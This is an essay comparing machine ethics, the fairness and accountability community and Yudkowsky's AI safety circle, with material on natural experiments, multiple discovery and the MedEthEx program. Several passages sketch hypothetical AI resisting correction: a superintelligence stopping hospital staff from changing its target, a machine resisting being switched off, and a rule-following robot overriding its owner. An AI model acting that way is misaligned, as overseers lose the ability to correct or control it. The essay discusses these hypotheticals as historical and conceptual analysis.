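# Machine ethics and AI ethics as alternative origins for AI safety

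## Three communities that worried about AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the field that tries to keep capable AI systems from causing severe harm through wrong goals, loss of control or misuse. Its best-known early advocates feared that machines far cleverer than people might kill everyone or take permanent control of humanity's future. Two other communities also worried about the dangers of AI but did not start from that fear. Machine ethicists, who began to organise in about 2004, try to build machines that can make ethical decisions. The fairness and accountability community, which began to form in the mid-2010s, studies how algorithms already in use harm people and groups. Today, "AI ethics" usually refers to this community and its allies.

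The differences between these groups matter to a dispute over whether anyone would have built a field concerned with catastrophic AI risk if Eliezer Yudkowsky and the institute he helped found in 2000 had not.

### Machine ethics

Older work on computers and ethics dealt with what people do with machines, such as breaking into them or copying software, while machine ethicists turned to what the machine does. Anderson and Anderson illustrate the change in the 2011 essay collection *Machine Ethics* by comparing an ordinary vacuum cleaner, which a person steers and answers for, with a Roomba, which steers itself. People want to hand over work that is dangerous or unpleasant, or that too few people are available to do, but they lose the benefit if they have to supervise every step. The machine therefore needs its own ethical principles, or a procedure for finding them, that it can apply in situations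 its designers did not foresee.

Even a simple machine can raise the problem. The same two editors describe a demonstration video of a robot that did little more than set and give reminders. It asked an elderly woman whether she had taken her medicine, told her to show it the empty pillbox, and lectured her on why the medicine mattered. A relative watched over the internet, and nothing in the video suggested that the woman knew. When she later had guests and sent the robot away, it replied, "You don't love me anymore." The editors object that the robot treated a competent adult like a child, that the relative probably invaded her privacy by watching, and that the robot's reply led a vulnerable person to expect affection from a device that has none.

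Philosophers and computer scientists made up most of the machine ethics community. *The status of machine ethics* (2007) reports that the two groups came together at a symposium in the autumn of 2005. AAAI, the main American society for AI research, hosted the meeting, and AAAI (2005) lists 19 papers from it. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) were among those who then made the case to engineers. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, they wanted to build what they called artificial moral agents, which are machines whose own choices take moral considerations into account. They put off the question of whether a machine can be truly moral and asked how to make one act as if it were.

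One of their typical questions is about driverless trains. Suppose one is out of control, and its computer detects five railway workers on one track and a child on the other. Should the computer take this into account when it steers, and if so, how?

### Fairness and accountability

On 12 December 2014, some of the researchers who build learning algorithms met in Montreal to discuss how those algorithms were affecting people. They met at a one-day workshop at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference. The organisers, Hardt and Barocas, wrote in *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* of "growing anxieties" about using machine learning in decisions about jobs, healthcare, schooling and policing. They were prompted by a review of "big data" that President Obama had called for early that year. The reviewers had warned that automated decisions could leave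 disadvantaged groups worse off even where nobody meant to discriminate.

Some of the organisers' questions, as NeurIPS records them, were mathematical. They asked which formal properties should count as fairness, how a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) can stay accurate once its builders have removed discriminatory bias, and whether it still works when the public knows which signals it relies on. Other questions were closer to auditing, such as how to test whether a classifier already in use complies with a policy.

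The subject was still new. mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014) is a blog report by a data scientist who had left a job in 2011 to study such questions and was "super excited" that the workshop had happened at all. The subject grew quickly, and in February 2018 the workshop's organisers and their allies opened a full conference, called FAT*, at New York University's law school. The conference, known since 2020 as ACM FAccT, announced beforehand that more than 450 people would attend, from computer science, statistics, the social sciences, law and public policy.

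PMLR's *Proceedings of the 1st Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* lists the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and Cynthia Dwork among its authors. One of the conference's keynote speakers was a law professor. One of the two best paper prizes went to a study of risk-prediction software used by staff at a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. That choice gives a fair idea of the community's interests, since a public agency used the software and mistakes would affect real families.

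The community also drew on older critical scholarship. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace AI ethics to applied ethics, critical theory (which examines how institutions keep some people in power over others) and the social study of science and technology. They begin their sketch of AI safety with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

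### The Singularity Institute and its Oxford neighbours

Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding to 27 July 2000 and lists Brian and Sabine Atkins as the other co-founders. Within about three years, according to the institute's own account, Yudkowsky had concluded that such a machine would not share human values unless somebody solved the problem of giving it those values. The institute turned most of its research to that problem, which researchers now call alignment.

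Its early followers met online and at its own events, largely outside the universities. SL4 was a mailing list for people interested in superintelligent machines and in transhumanism, the project of using technology to change the human condition. Later came the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, and LessWrong, a community blog that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, morality and AI. The institute passed the Summit to another organisation and then, in January 2013, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) announced "a singular focus on research" and kept its stated mission, "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". It typically asks how people can give a machine cleverer than themselves goals that they would not regret.

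Bostrom was working on related questions at Oxford. He founded the university's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, partly to study dangers to the whole human species (Alignment Forum, *Existential risk*). He also wrote two of the definitions that later arguments depend on.

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines *superintelligence* as an intellect that far outdoes the cleverest people at nearly everything, including original science, sound judgement and dealing with others. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess falls far short, because it can do nothing else. To qualify, a single machine would have to outdo the best physicists at physics, the best diplomats at diplomacy, and so on through nearly every other skill. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects,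 and nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community" in real time.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defines an *existential risk* as one where a bad outcome would destroy intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In Bostrom's view, an all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have met this definition, but a smaller one between India and Pakistan would not, however many people it killed, because humanity could recover. *Catastrophic risk* is a wider term for harm on the scale of a society or the world, so it covers both wars.

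Bostrom's list of existential risks includes a badly programmed superintelligence. In his example, someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. This could happen without malice if the machine had a goal, enough power to pursue it, and no reason to stop where its makers would have wanted.

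*Existential-risk framing* means treating the possible destruction or disempowerment of humanity as the main reason to work on AI's dangers. MIRI today is a clear example, since it describes its research and public outreach as an effort to help prevent human extinction. In a later paper, *Existential Risk*, Bostrom argues that reducing such risks can be a strong general guide to action for utilitarians. Without this framing, people might still study the same technical faults, such as programs following instructions too literally, because those faults lose money or injure patients.

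### One hospital, three sets of questions

Allen and colleagues ask readers how they would feel if an automated medical system denied a loved one a life-saving operation. Such a system in a large hospital might read patients' records, predict how much each patient would gain from surgery, and order the waiting list. Its managers might have told it to shorten the list.

A machine ethicist would look at how the program decides. One patient may have the most years to gain, another may be in the most pain, and a third may have been promised a date for surgery. The machine ethicist would check whether the program represents these considerations, can weigh them against each other, and can give a reason that a patient would understand. Anderson and Anderson think it unwise to let machines act alone in areas where ethicists disagree, such as rationing care. Susan Leigh Anderson recommends starting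 with programs that advise people, so a machine ethicist might well start by building the hospital a program that advises its surgeons and leaves the decision to them.

A fairness researcher would ask which patients end up at the bottom of the list. If the program learned to estimate need from records of past treatment, and poorer patients had seen doctors less often, it would unintentionally rank them as healthier than they are. The researcher would also ask whether a patient can find out why she ranks low, whom she can appeal to, and whether an outsider can check the program against the hospital's own rules. Another practical worry is that once doctors learn what moves a patient up the list, some will write their notes to improve their patients' ranking.

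Someone from Yudkowsky's circle would probably be interested in this program only as a small example of a general fault. The managers asked for a shorter list, and a program can shorten a list by turning sick people away. In a real hospital, somebody notices and changes the target. A superintelligence put in charge with the same target might predict that the staff would change it, and prevent them from doing so because the change would leave the list longer. The question then is whether the machine's goal matches what people meant, and whether they can still correct the machine once it is more capable than they are.

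These questions overlap, but an engineer could answer one set and leave the others open. A program might treat every group of patients alike and still be unable to give any ethical reason for its ranking. The communities also disagree about where a bad ranking comes from. Roytburg and Miller observe that safety researchers often trace such a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to a social and technical system that reproduces old inequalities on a larger scale. So a safety researcher would start with the target that the managers set, and an ethics researcher would start with the unequal access to doctors that shaped the records.

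### The founder claim and its rival

Sources differ on how much of AI safety to credit to Yudkowsky. IAI's speaker profile, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, says he "founded the field of AI Safety". MIRI, his own institute, makes a milder claim in its *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, which calls him "a founding researcher of the field of AI alignment", although MIRI also describes itself as the first organisation to work on the alignment of superintelligence as a technical problem. The newspaper DT Next describes him as "among the first" to warn of the risks from powerful AI. Roytburg and Miller, as noted, name Bostrom alongside him.

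The disputed claim is a counterfactual, unlike the statements above, which describe what happened. The claim is that without Yudkowsky there would have been no field of AI risk, meaning no body of researchers with meetings, funding and shared problems who devote themselves to the chance of catastrophe. The rival claim is that the field would have formed anyway, because as machines grew more capable, other people would have seen the same danger and organised around it, perhaps later and in a different vocabulary. Someone can hold the rival view and still believe that Yudkowsky founded the field, since another person might have founded it five years later if he hadn't.

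Machine ethics and the fairness and accountability community offer better evidence than speculation about whether people would have come to fear AI catastrophe without Yudkowsky. Both brought together capable people who thought AI could do harm and had the time and venues to work out how. Neither started from extinction; Allen and colleagues wrote at the outset that advanced robots would not enslave or exterminate humanity. If thinking hard about AI naturally leads to worry about catastrophe, some of these people should have reached that worry independently. If the worry depended on Yudkowsky, most of them should never have developed it, or should have done so only after someone from his circle introduced it. The dates make this harder to judge. The Singularity Institute was already five years old when the machine ethicists met in 2005, and LessWrong was well established by the time of the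 Montreal workshop, so anyone in either community who did come to fear catastrophe may have read about it there first.

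## What a natural experiment in the history of ideas can show

Nobody can rerun the years since 2000 without Yudkowsky, so the next best method is a *natural experiment*, which compares cases that differ in the factor of interest because of past events rather than a researcher's intervention. Jared Diamond, a geographer, and James Robinson, who studies governments and economies, edited a book of such comparisons, *Natural Experiments of History* (2010). Reviewers' criticisms of the book are a good guide to what the method needs.

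### Haiti, Napoleon and the missing factor

In Scientific American's *Doing Science in the Past*, Michael Shermer retells Diamond's comparison of Haiti with the Dominican Republic, which share the island of Hispaniola. France took the western half of the island in 1697 and came to hold about 500,000 slaves there, compared with 15,000 to 30,000 on the Spanish side. The French also exported timber, so the west lost its forests and then much of its soil. After independence, the Haitians distrusted Europeans and avoided trading with them, while the Dominicans exported goods and attracted immigrants. Diamond thinks these political differences explain much of why Haiti is poor and its neighbour is not.

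Haiti and the Dominican Republic share the island of Hispaniola, but Currie (2010) points out in *Tests in Time* that their environments differ, since the Dominican side gets more rain. France was also richer than Spain, and the Haitians came to speak a Creole that isolated them from other countries. One or more of these differences might have mattered, and two countries are too few to separate their effects. Diamond admits this and suggests adding other Caribbean islands. In another study, Diamond and a colleague compared 69 Pacific islands, which was enough to show statistically that Easter Island was unusually easy to deforest. The dispute about Yudkowsky is more like the Hispaniola comparison, because it has two main cases that differ in many ways.

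Monasterio (2010), in *Resenha Bibliográfica*, prefers a stricter definition, under which cases must have received the "treatment" at random, or at least for reasons unconnected with the outcome. Only three of the book's seven chapters meet it. One covers the French invasions of Germany, which brought a civil code and abolished the guilds. The researchers give evidence that Napoleon did not pick regions for their growth prospects. Currie reports that towns in the invaded regions then grew faster than towns elsewhere, except where rulers restored the old institutions after Napoleon fell.

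Bourgeois-Gironde and Monnet (2021), in *Natural Experiments and Causality in Economic History*, set out the logic behind such studies. The supposed cause must affect the outcome without the outcome affecting it, and no omitted factor may influence both. Suppose that people who read Yudkowsky in 2005 feared AI catastrophe much more than people who didn't. The reading may have persuaded them, but they weren't assigned to read him at random. People who already feared intelligent machines had a good reason to join a mailing list about them, so the fear may have come first. Or an interest in transhumanism may have led to both the reading and the fear.

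### Discoveries made more than once

Sociologists of science have long used a simpler comparison. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Their list includes the telephone, with Bell and Gray in the same year, and ether as an anaesthetic, with five claimants in the 1840s. Such cases suggest that once the necessary knowledge and tools exist, and enough people are working on a problem, somebody will solve it.

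Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, calls these cases "multiples" and observes that scholars had kept rediscovering this idea for centuries. Two years earlier he had made the bolder claim, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". Where only one person had made a discovery, Merton thought other scientists would have made it too if the news had not reached them first. John Hedley Brooke gives one of Merton's better arguments for this. Working scientists worry a great deal about priority, and they would have little reason to hurry if they did not expect a rival to make the discovery first.

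If Merton is right about AI risk too, somebody else would have founded the field. But Merton also points out that historians usually don't know how many people tried and failed to make a discovery, so they cannot say how many people, of what ability, must work on a problem before it is likely to be solved within a given time. With few enough people, he warns, the discovery may be "anything but inevitable". Far fewer people were working on what goals to give a superintelligence in 2000 than on the telegraph and its successors in the 1870s.

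A discovery can also fail to spread. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist, made many discoveries that other scientists did not know about and had to repeat. Merton thinks duplicated work is often useful because a second or third announcement gives other scientists another chance to notice a discovery.

Merton also gives credit to individuals. He describes a scientific genius as someone who does the work of many lesser scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them. A founder can therefore matter a great deal without being indispensable. If Yudkowsky had not written about AI, perhaps five other people would each have produced part of the argument, over a longer period, and somebody else would have had to put the parts together.

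### Did science have to turn out this way?

Philosophers have a related dispute about the content of science. In 2000 Ian Hacking asked how inevitable the results of successful science are. *Inevitabilists* think that anyone who investigated the same subject successfully would reach roughly the same results, while *contingentists* think that an equally successful science could have reached quite different ones. Léna Soler, Emiliano Trizio and Andrew Pickering edited *Science as It Could Have Been* (2015), which Kidd describes in *Other Histories, Other Sciences* as the first volume on the subject. One question in *Review of Science as It Could Have Been* is whether successful science could do without our most cherished theories.

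Even an inevitabilist could accept the founder claim. Inevitabilism is about what people will find if they investigate a subject, not whether they will investigate it. Anyone who studies prime numbers competently will find that there are infinitely many, but a society might never study them. Similarly, perhaps anyone who thinks hard about a capable machine with a fixed goal will see that it has a reason to stop people from changing that goal. The argument about Yudkowsky is mostly over whether anyone else would have thought hard about this and persuaded others to spend their careers on it.

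Merton's work on seventeenth-century England separates why scientists study a subject from what they find. Sailors could not find their longitude at sea, and *Classics in Historiography of Science* reports Merton's view that this practical need drew scientists to the motion of the Moon, which might serve as a clock. The need helps explain why Newton and others worked on the subject, but not what they found, which depended on Newton's physics and on how accurately astronomers could measure.

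### A world without Darwin

In *Darwin Deleted* (2013), a book of counterfactual history, the historian of biology Peter Bowler removes Charles Darwin from the nineteenth century and works out what biologists would have believed instead. They would still have accepted evolution, but other models of how it happens would have had more influence than natural selection, as *Evolving Without Darwin* (Dentinger 2014) explains.

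The obvious objection is that Alfred Russel Wallace sent Darwin an outline of natural selection in 1858. Bowler's answer, in Marek Kohn's summary, is that several people glimpsed the principle but nobody else would have developed a powerful enough theory and established it before other thinkers set a different agenda. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, Bowler's book makes a convincing case that biologists would still have discovered natural selection independently in the early twentieth century, when a generation had grown up used to evolution. Biologists today would then believe much the same as they do now.

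So Bowler thinks that Darwin was indispensable in 1859 but no longer was by about 1920. A similar answer about Yudkowsky would partly support both sides, though a delay could matter more with AI than with the theory of evolution, because companies would have kept building more capable machines in the meantime.

Nobody can check a counterfactual of this size directly, and it becomes less reliable the further it departs from real history. In Diamond and Robinson's book, Nathan Nunn estimates how rich African countries would be if the slave trades had never happened. Monasterio replies that such a world would be so different that Nunn's statistics might not apply to it, and compares the exercise to a spoof in which the Earth is flat and Columbus's ships fall off the edge. Removing one writer changes less than removing the slave trades, but the writer's readers, and the people they hired or funded,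 would also have done something else.

### Four conditions

A *lineage* is a line of researchers, venues and texts in which later work takes its problems and methods from earlier work. Comparing lineages can tell us about a world without Yudkowsky only if the comparison meets four conditions, at least roughly:

- The lineages are independent, so that neither took the idea from the other.
- Their members had similar evidence to think about.
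- They had enough time to reach the idea.
- Nobody chose the lineages because of how they turned out.

The evidence condition is the easiest to understand. We can't learn whether germ theory needed Louis Pasteur by studying doctors who had no microscopes and never thought of germs.

The result of a natural experiment can depend on when it is measured. Nunn's study found that the African countries that lost the most people to the slave trades had the lowest incomes in 2000. Frankema reports in *Book Reviews* (2016) that when he and Marlous van Waijenburg repeated the calculation for earlier dates, they found no sign of the effect in 1950, 1960 or 1970. It became statistically significant only from 1980, after many African economies had collapsed. Frankema does not think this refutes Nunn, but anyone who had stopped measuring in 1970 would have concluded that the slave trades had not affected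 incomes. Similarly, a community that shows no interest in AI catastrophe after ten years might show a good deal of interest after twenty.

Monasterio points out that another contributor, James Belich, breaks the rule about outcomes. Belich finds that nineteenth-century frontier regions went through a boom, a crash and then a rescue by exports. But his sample contains only regions that completed all three stages, so it leaves out any region that crashed and never recovered, which would be evidence against the pattern. A historian of AI could make the same mistake by studying the people who independently came to fear catastrophe and ignoring the much larger number who had the same opportunity and didn't.

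### Galton's problem

Researchers who compare cases have long had difficulty establishing that the cases are independent. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in some 350 societies to a meeting in London. He argued that certain customs went together because one tended to produce the other. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many of the societies had copied their neighbours or inherited the customs from a common ancestor. If twenty neighbouring peoples all took a custom from one source, they count as a single case. Anthropologists still call this *Galton's problem*.

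One remedy is to reconstruct the family tree. Currie praises Patrick Kirch's chapter on Polynesia for doing this. Kirch compares three island societies, and wider research on how Polynesian peoples are related lets him distinguish between what the islanders inherited from their common ancestors and what changed after they settled in different places. For researchers, the equivalent is to find out who read what, who taught whom, and when they met.

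A shared source does not always undermine this comparison. Suppose that Yudkowsky and a machine ethicist both began to worry about robots after reading Isaac Asimov. They would not have arrived at the worry fully independently, but the machine ethicist would still have had it in a world without Yudkowsky, because Asimov's stories would still exist. A machine ethicist who got the worry from Yudkowsky's essays might not have had it in that world.

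Contact can also spoil evidence that the idea needed Yudkowsky, though people seem to notice this less often. Merton's forestalled scientists stopped work because somebody else had already made the discovery. A researcher who knew that the Singularity Institute was working on superintelligence might likewise have left the subject to it. Another might have liked the question but avoided it out of dislike for the people asking it. Both might have taken up the idea if nobody else had, so their silence wouldn't show that it needed him.

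### Five grades of convergence

*Convergence* means that separate lineages arrive at the same question, concept, priority or institution. People often argue past each other about it because a passing remark and a funded research programme can both count. It therefore helps to divide convergence into five grades, which the table applies to one danger, a machine that resists correction.

| Grade | What a group would have to do |
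|---|---|
| Noticing the hazard | Remark that a capable machine might stop people from switching it off |
| Stating the technical problem | Explain why a machine with a goal would resist, precisely enough for other researchers to work on it |
| Ranking it high | Put it ahead of other problems when dividing up time or money |
| Building institutions | Set up jobs, meetings and funds that would survive the departure of the first enthusiasts |
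| Proposing workable remedies | Offer a way of keeping the machine correctable that other people can test and use |

Natural selection is a fair test of these distinctions, if we read "hazard" as "something that needs explaining". Many naturalists before Darwin noticed that living things vary and that most die young. Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner, stated the mechanism in 1831 and suggested that it could produce new species. But he put this in the appendix to a book about growing timber for warships, and did not spend the following years developing it, as Darwin did for about twenty years. Wallace and Darwin converged on the importance of the idea as well as its content.

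Even then, little happened at first. Friends of Darwin arranged for the Linnean Society in London to hear both men's work in July 1858, and the society's president later remarked that the year had brought no striking discoveries. Darwin's book of 1859, and allies with posts and influence, made evolution a subject that biologists had to deal with, though natural selection itself remained in dispute for decades. Historians can count at least three discoverers of the idea and still credit Darwin and his allies with making other biologists take it seriously.

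Longitude is a better test of the remedy grade than natural selection, which needed no remedy. Governments ranked the problem very high, and in 1714 the British Parliament offered a large prize and appointed commissioners to judge the entries. Sailors still waited about half a century for reliable methods, until John Harrison's sea clock and tables for finding the time from the Moon's position arrived almost together. The grades therefore need not come in order or together. Matthew stated a problem and its solution without ranking them high, and Parliament built an institution long before anyone had a workable remedy.

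The founder claim, that there would have been no field of AI risk without Yudkowsky, is mainly about who came first and who built the institutions. A machine ethicist's remark in 2006 that robots might one day be hard to switch off would be good evidence that people could notice the hazard without Yudkowsky, but weak evidence that they would have founded a field.

### What to ask about the two communities

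To judge whether the fields developed independently, we need to know who had read whose work, and when. For machine ethics, this means finding out whether the organisers of the 2005 symposium had already read Yudkowsky or Bostrom, and when anyone from the Singularity Institute first wrote for machine ethicists or attended their meetings. For the fairness researchers, who organised nine years later, it means finding out whether they formed their view of catastrophic risk on their own or in response to people who were already promoting concern about it.

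Whether the groups had similar evidence depends partly on what each expected. All of them could look at the same machines, but a researcher who thought human-level AI was a century away had little reason to plan for it. We therefore need to know whether machine ethicists expected human-level AI, and how soon. We also need to know whether fairness researchers thought they could learn anything about far more capable systems from software that scored families for possible child neglect. AI's rapid improvement in later years allows a further check. If members of either community changed their minds as AI improved, without new arguments from Yudkowsky's circle, then the weakness of earlier machines probably explains some of their earlier lack of interest.

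The experiment's value depends on how much time each community had before contact. If machine ethicists met the Singularity Institute's ideas within two or three years of organising, historians can observe very little of what they would have done alone. A survey of either community in 2010 or 2015 might also give a different answer from one in 2025.

The hardest condition to meet may be that nobody chose the cases for their outcome. Machine ethics and AI ethics are interesting partly because neither started from concern about human extinction, so selecting them comes close to choosing cases by their outcome. Historians also tend to classify people by where they ended up. A machine ethicist who came to fear catastrophe and changed jobs may now appear in the history of AI safety, which would make machine ethicists as a group look less worried than they were. To find out whether this happened,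 and how often, someone would have to start with everyone who contributed to the 19 papers at the 2005 symposium or to the 2018 fairness conference, and follow them all, including those who left.

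## How machine ethics defined a moral machine, and whether such a machine would be safe

Machine ethicists and Yudkowsky's circle may have been working on the same problem under different names. If so, people outside that circle had already stated the technical problem of AI safety, which would count against the founder claim. Whether they were depends on what machine ethicists meant by a moral machine, how they tried to build one, and whether a very capable machine of that kind would still be safe.

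### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor published the field's best-known classification in 2006 and illustrated it with examples in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007). An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone meant them to. Moor's examples include a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduced the demand for slave boys as riders. An *implicit ethical agent* has safeguards in its design. A cash machine, for example, checks that the customer has enough money and often limits daily withdrawals. Its designers did the ethical thinking beforehand, for situations they could list.

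An *explicit ethical agent* works out what it should do. It picks out the ethically important facts of a situation and settles conflicts between principles. Anderson and Anderson report that Moor compared such an agent to a chess program, which represents the board, identifies the legal moves, and assesses each one by how far it helps to checkmate the other king. The agent would represent the situation, identify the possible actions, and assess each one by an ethical theory.

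A *full ethical agent* can do all this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (its thoughts are about things in the world). Moor's example is a normal adult human. He advises machine ethicists to aim for explicit agents, because full agents might never exist and implicit ones are too modest a goal for robots that work with less and less supervision. Researchers still use these categories. Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether they can help regulators under the European Union's AI Act.

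Moor thinks an explicit agent needs neither consciousness nor free will, since a chess program can play well without them. People need free will partly to resist temptation and selfishness, but engineers might build robots without these weaknesses that are "more like angels than us". But Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns the solar system into a calculator has no temptations either, so removing human weaknesses would not be enough to make a machine safe.

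The line between implicit and explicit agents is sometimes unclear. Anderson and Anderson mention neural networks, which can learn to behave ethically from examples. Such a network might handle new situations well without containing any principle a person could read. Today's language models raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale. They discuss ethical dilemmas fluently and give reasons, as an explicit agent should, but nobody can be sure those reasons produced their answers.

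### Autonomy and sensitivity

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen rate machines on two scales, autonomy (how much a machine does without a person's help) and sensitivity to ethical considerations. A machine with *operational morality*, such as a gun with a childproof catch, is low on both, and its designers and users decide which values it serves. A machine with *functional morality* can assess and respond to some ethical features of its situation. A machine with *full moral agency* would be high on both scales, as people are.

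An autopilot flies an aircraft by itself but takes account of very few ethical facts. A program that advises doctors might take account of many, but it can only give advice. On Wallach and Allen's view, both have some functional morality. Tavani (2011) observes in *Can we Develop Artificial Agents Capable of Making Good Moral Decisions?* that Moor would class the autopilot as an implicit ethical agent. The classifications differ because Moor looks at where the ethical reasoning takes place, which for an autopilot is in its designers' heads, while Wallach and Allen look at how much the machine can do without its designers.

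They had a practical reason for wanting machines to move up these scales. Allen and colleagues point out that hundreds of engineers may work on different parts of one machine, so perhaps nobody fully understands how the whole will respond to a new situation. A robot that injures someone because it did not foresee the harm is no more morally to blame than a toaster that catches fire, but the person is still injured. They conclude that an autonomous machine must be able to foresee harm and choose its actions accordingly.

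Neither scale measures whether people can stop the machine. A robot could act very independently and be highly sensitive to ethical considerations, yet prevent anyone from switching it off.

### Rules, learning and mixtures

*Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) describes three approaches to building a moral machine: top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. A top-down designer programs an ethical theory or a set of rules into the machine. A bottom-up designer lets the machine learn from experience, perhaps by rewarding good behaviour, much as adults bring up a child. A hybrid approach combines the two.

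Even simple ethical theories are hard to implement top-down. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach notes that a computer trying to bring about the greatest good for the greatest number would need to know a great deal about the world, human psychology and the effects of each action. Allen and colleagues also argue that an action's consequences have essentially no end, so no computer could finish adding them up.

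Rules can also go wrong when a machine follows them thoroughly. The first of Isaac Asimov's three laws for his fictional robots forbids them to injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. Moor points out that a household robot might therefore have to leave home and travel the world preventing accidents. It might also interfere with many of its owner's plans, because most plans involve some risk of harm.

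Moor's example resembles the worry in Yudkowsky's circle that a goal that sounds good could lead a machine to override people. Moor took the example from Asimov rather than Yudkowsky, so it is fair evidence that machine ethicists could have noticed this hazard independently. But Moor treats it as a fault in Asimov's ethics and does not ask how the owner would regain control of the robot.

Bottom-up designs looked remote at the time. Wallach wrote in 2009 that algorithms could not learn even as well as very young children. Allen and colleagues also doubted that training would produce reliably good machines, because bringing up children doesn't reliably produce good adults. Engineers have since made enormous progress with learning, and language models now learn to discuss ethics from vast amounts of text and feedback. This progress has weakened Wallach's objection much more than the doubt about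 reliability.

Wallach expected successful designs to combine both approaches and add abilities such as reading people's emotions and understanding that other people have different beliefs. The most detailed early example combined a philosopher's list of duties with a program that learned how to choose between them.

### MedEthEx and the patient who refuses treatment

Anderson, Anderson and Armen began with a simpler program in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006). They named it JEREMY, after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. For each possible action, the user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure each person would feel, on a scale from 2 to −2, and how likely this is. JEREMY converts the likelihood to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplies it by the pleasure score, and adds up the results for everyone affected. If an outing would very probably delight Ann and has a moderate chance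 of mildly annoying Ben, it scores (2 × 0.8) − (1 × 0.5) = 1.1. JEREMY recommends the action with the highest total.

The researchers then moved away from this theory because it can allow someone to kill one unimportant person to save five important ones. They preferred the view of the British philosopher W. D. Ross that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm. Ross called these duties *prima facie* because a stronger duty can override any of them in a particular case. He listed seven but offered only intuition for choosing between them, and intuition would let people excuse almost anything. The researchers wanted a program to learn a better method from cases on which ethicists agree.

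Their program, MedEthEx, gives advice on one kind of dilemma. A doctor has recommended a treatment and a competent adult patient has refused it. The doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties matter here:

- *Nonmaleficence* is the duty to avoid causing or allowing harm.
- *Beneficence* is the duty to do good, which here means improving the patient's quality of life.
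- *Respect for autonomy* is the duty to let patients make their own decisions.

A decision is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation and the likely results of refusing, and is free enough from outside pressures, such as lack of money, and from inner ones, such as pain or irrational fear.

Each action gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. Suppose a patient will probably die without the treatment they have refused. Accepting the refusal scores −2 on nonmaleficence because the doctor could have prevented severe harm, and trying again to change the patient's mind scores +2. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting scores +2 if the doctor believes the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if not.

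The researchers trained MedEthEx on four cases:

- **Antibiotic.** A man refuses a drug that would almost certainly cure a deadly infection, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid it. The doctor should accept, since the decision is fully the patient's own.
- **Symptom relief.** A man with a virus refuses a drug that could only ease some symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The doctor should accept, since little is at stake.
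- **Chemotherapy.** A man with incurable cancer refuses treatment that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer. The doctor should try again.
- **Facial surgery.** A man refuses simple, safe surgery to remove a large growth from his face, and the doctor thinks that depression is the reason. The doctor should try again, since the operation could vastly improve his life.

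The table gives each action's scores for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order. The last column gives the right action's scores minus the wrong action's.

| Case | Try again | Accept | Right action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| Symptom relief | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| Chemotherapy | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
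| Facial surgery | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

MedEthEx learned from these cases by *inductive logic programming*, a method that finds general logical rules from true and false examples. The true examples were the four correct rankings, such as "accepting is better than trying again" in the antibiotic case. The researchers made four false examples by swapping the two actions in each ranking. The program then looked for conditions that fit every true example and no false one.

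In the antibiotic case, accepting is ahead by 3 on autonomy. None of the false examples is ahead by more than 2 on autonomy, so one condition is enough to separate this case from all of them: an action is right if it is ahead by at least 3 on autonomy, however far behind it is on the other duties. The facial surgery case needs two conditions. The action must be ahead by at least 3 on beneficence and behind by no more than 2 on autonomy.

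The full rule has four parts, one for each training case. An action is better than the alternative if it meets all the conditions in any one row.

| Training case behind it | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | any | any | ahead by 3 or more |
| Symptom relief | behind by 1 at most | behind by 3 at most | behind by 1 at most |
| Chemotherapy | ahead by 1 or more | any | behind by 2 at most |
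| Facial surgery | any | ahead by 3 or more | behind by 2 at most |

As Anderson and colleagues describe the result, a doctor should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate nonmaleficence to any degree or seriously violate beneficence. This fits Ross's view that the duty to avoid harm is stronger than the duty to do good, although nobody had programmed that view into the system.

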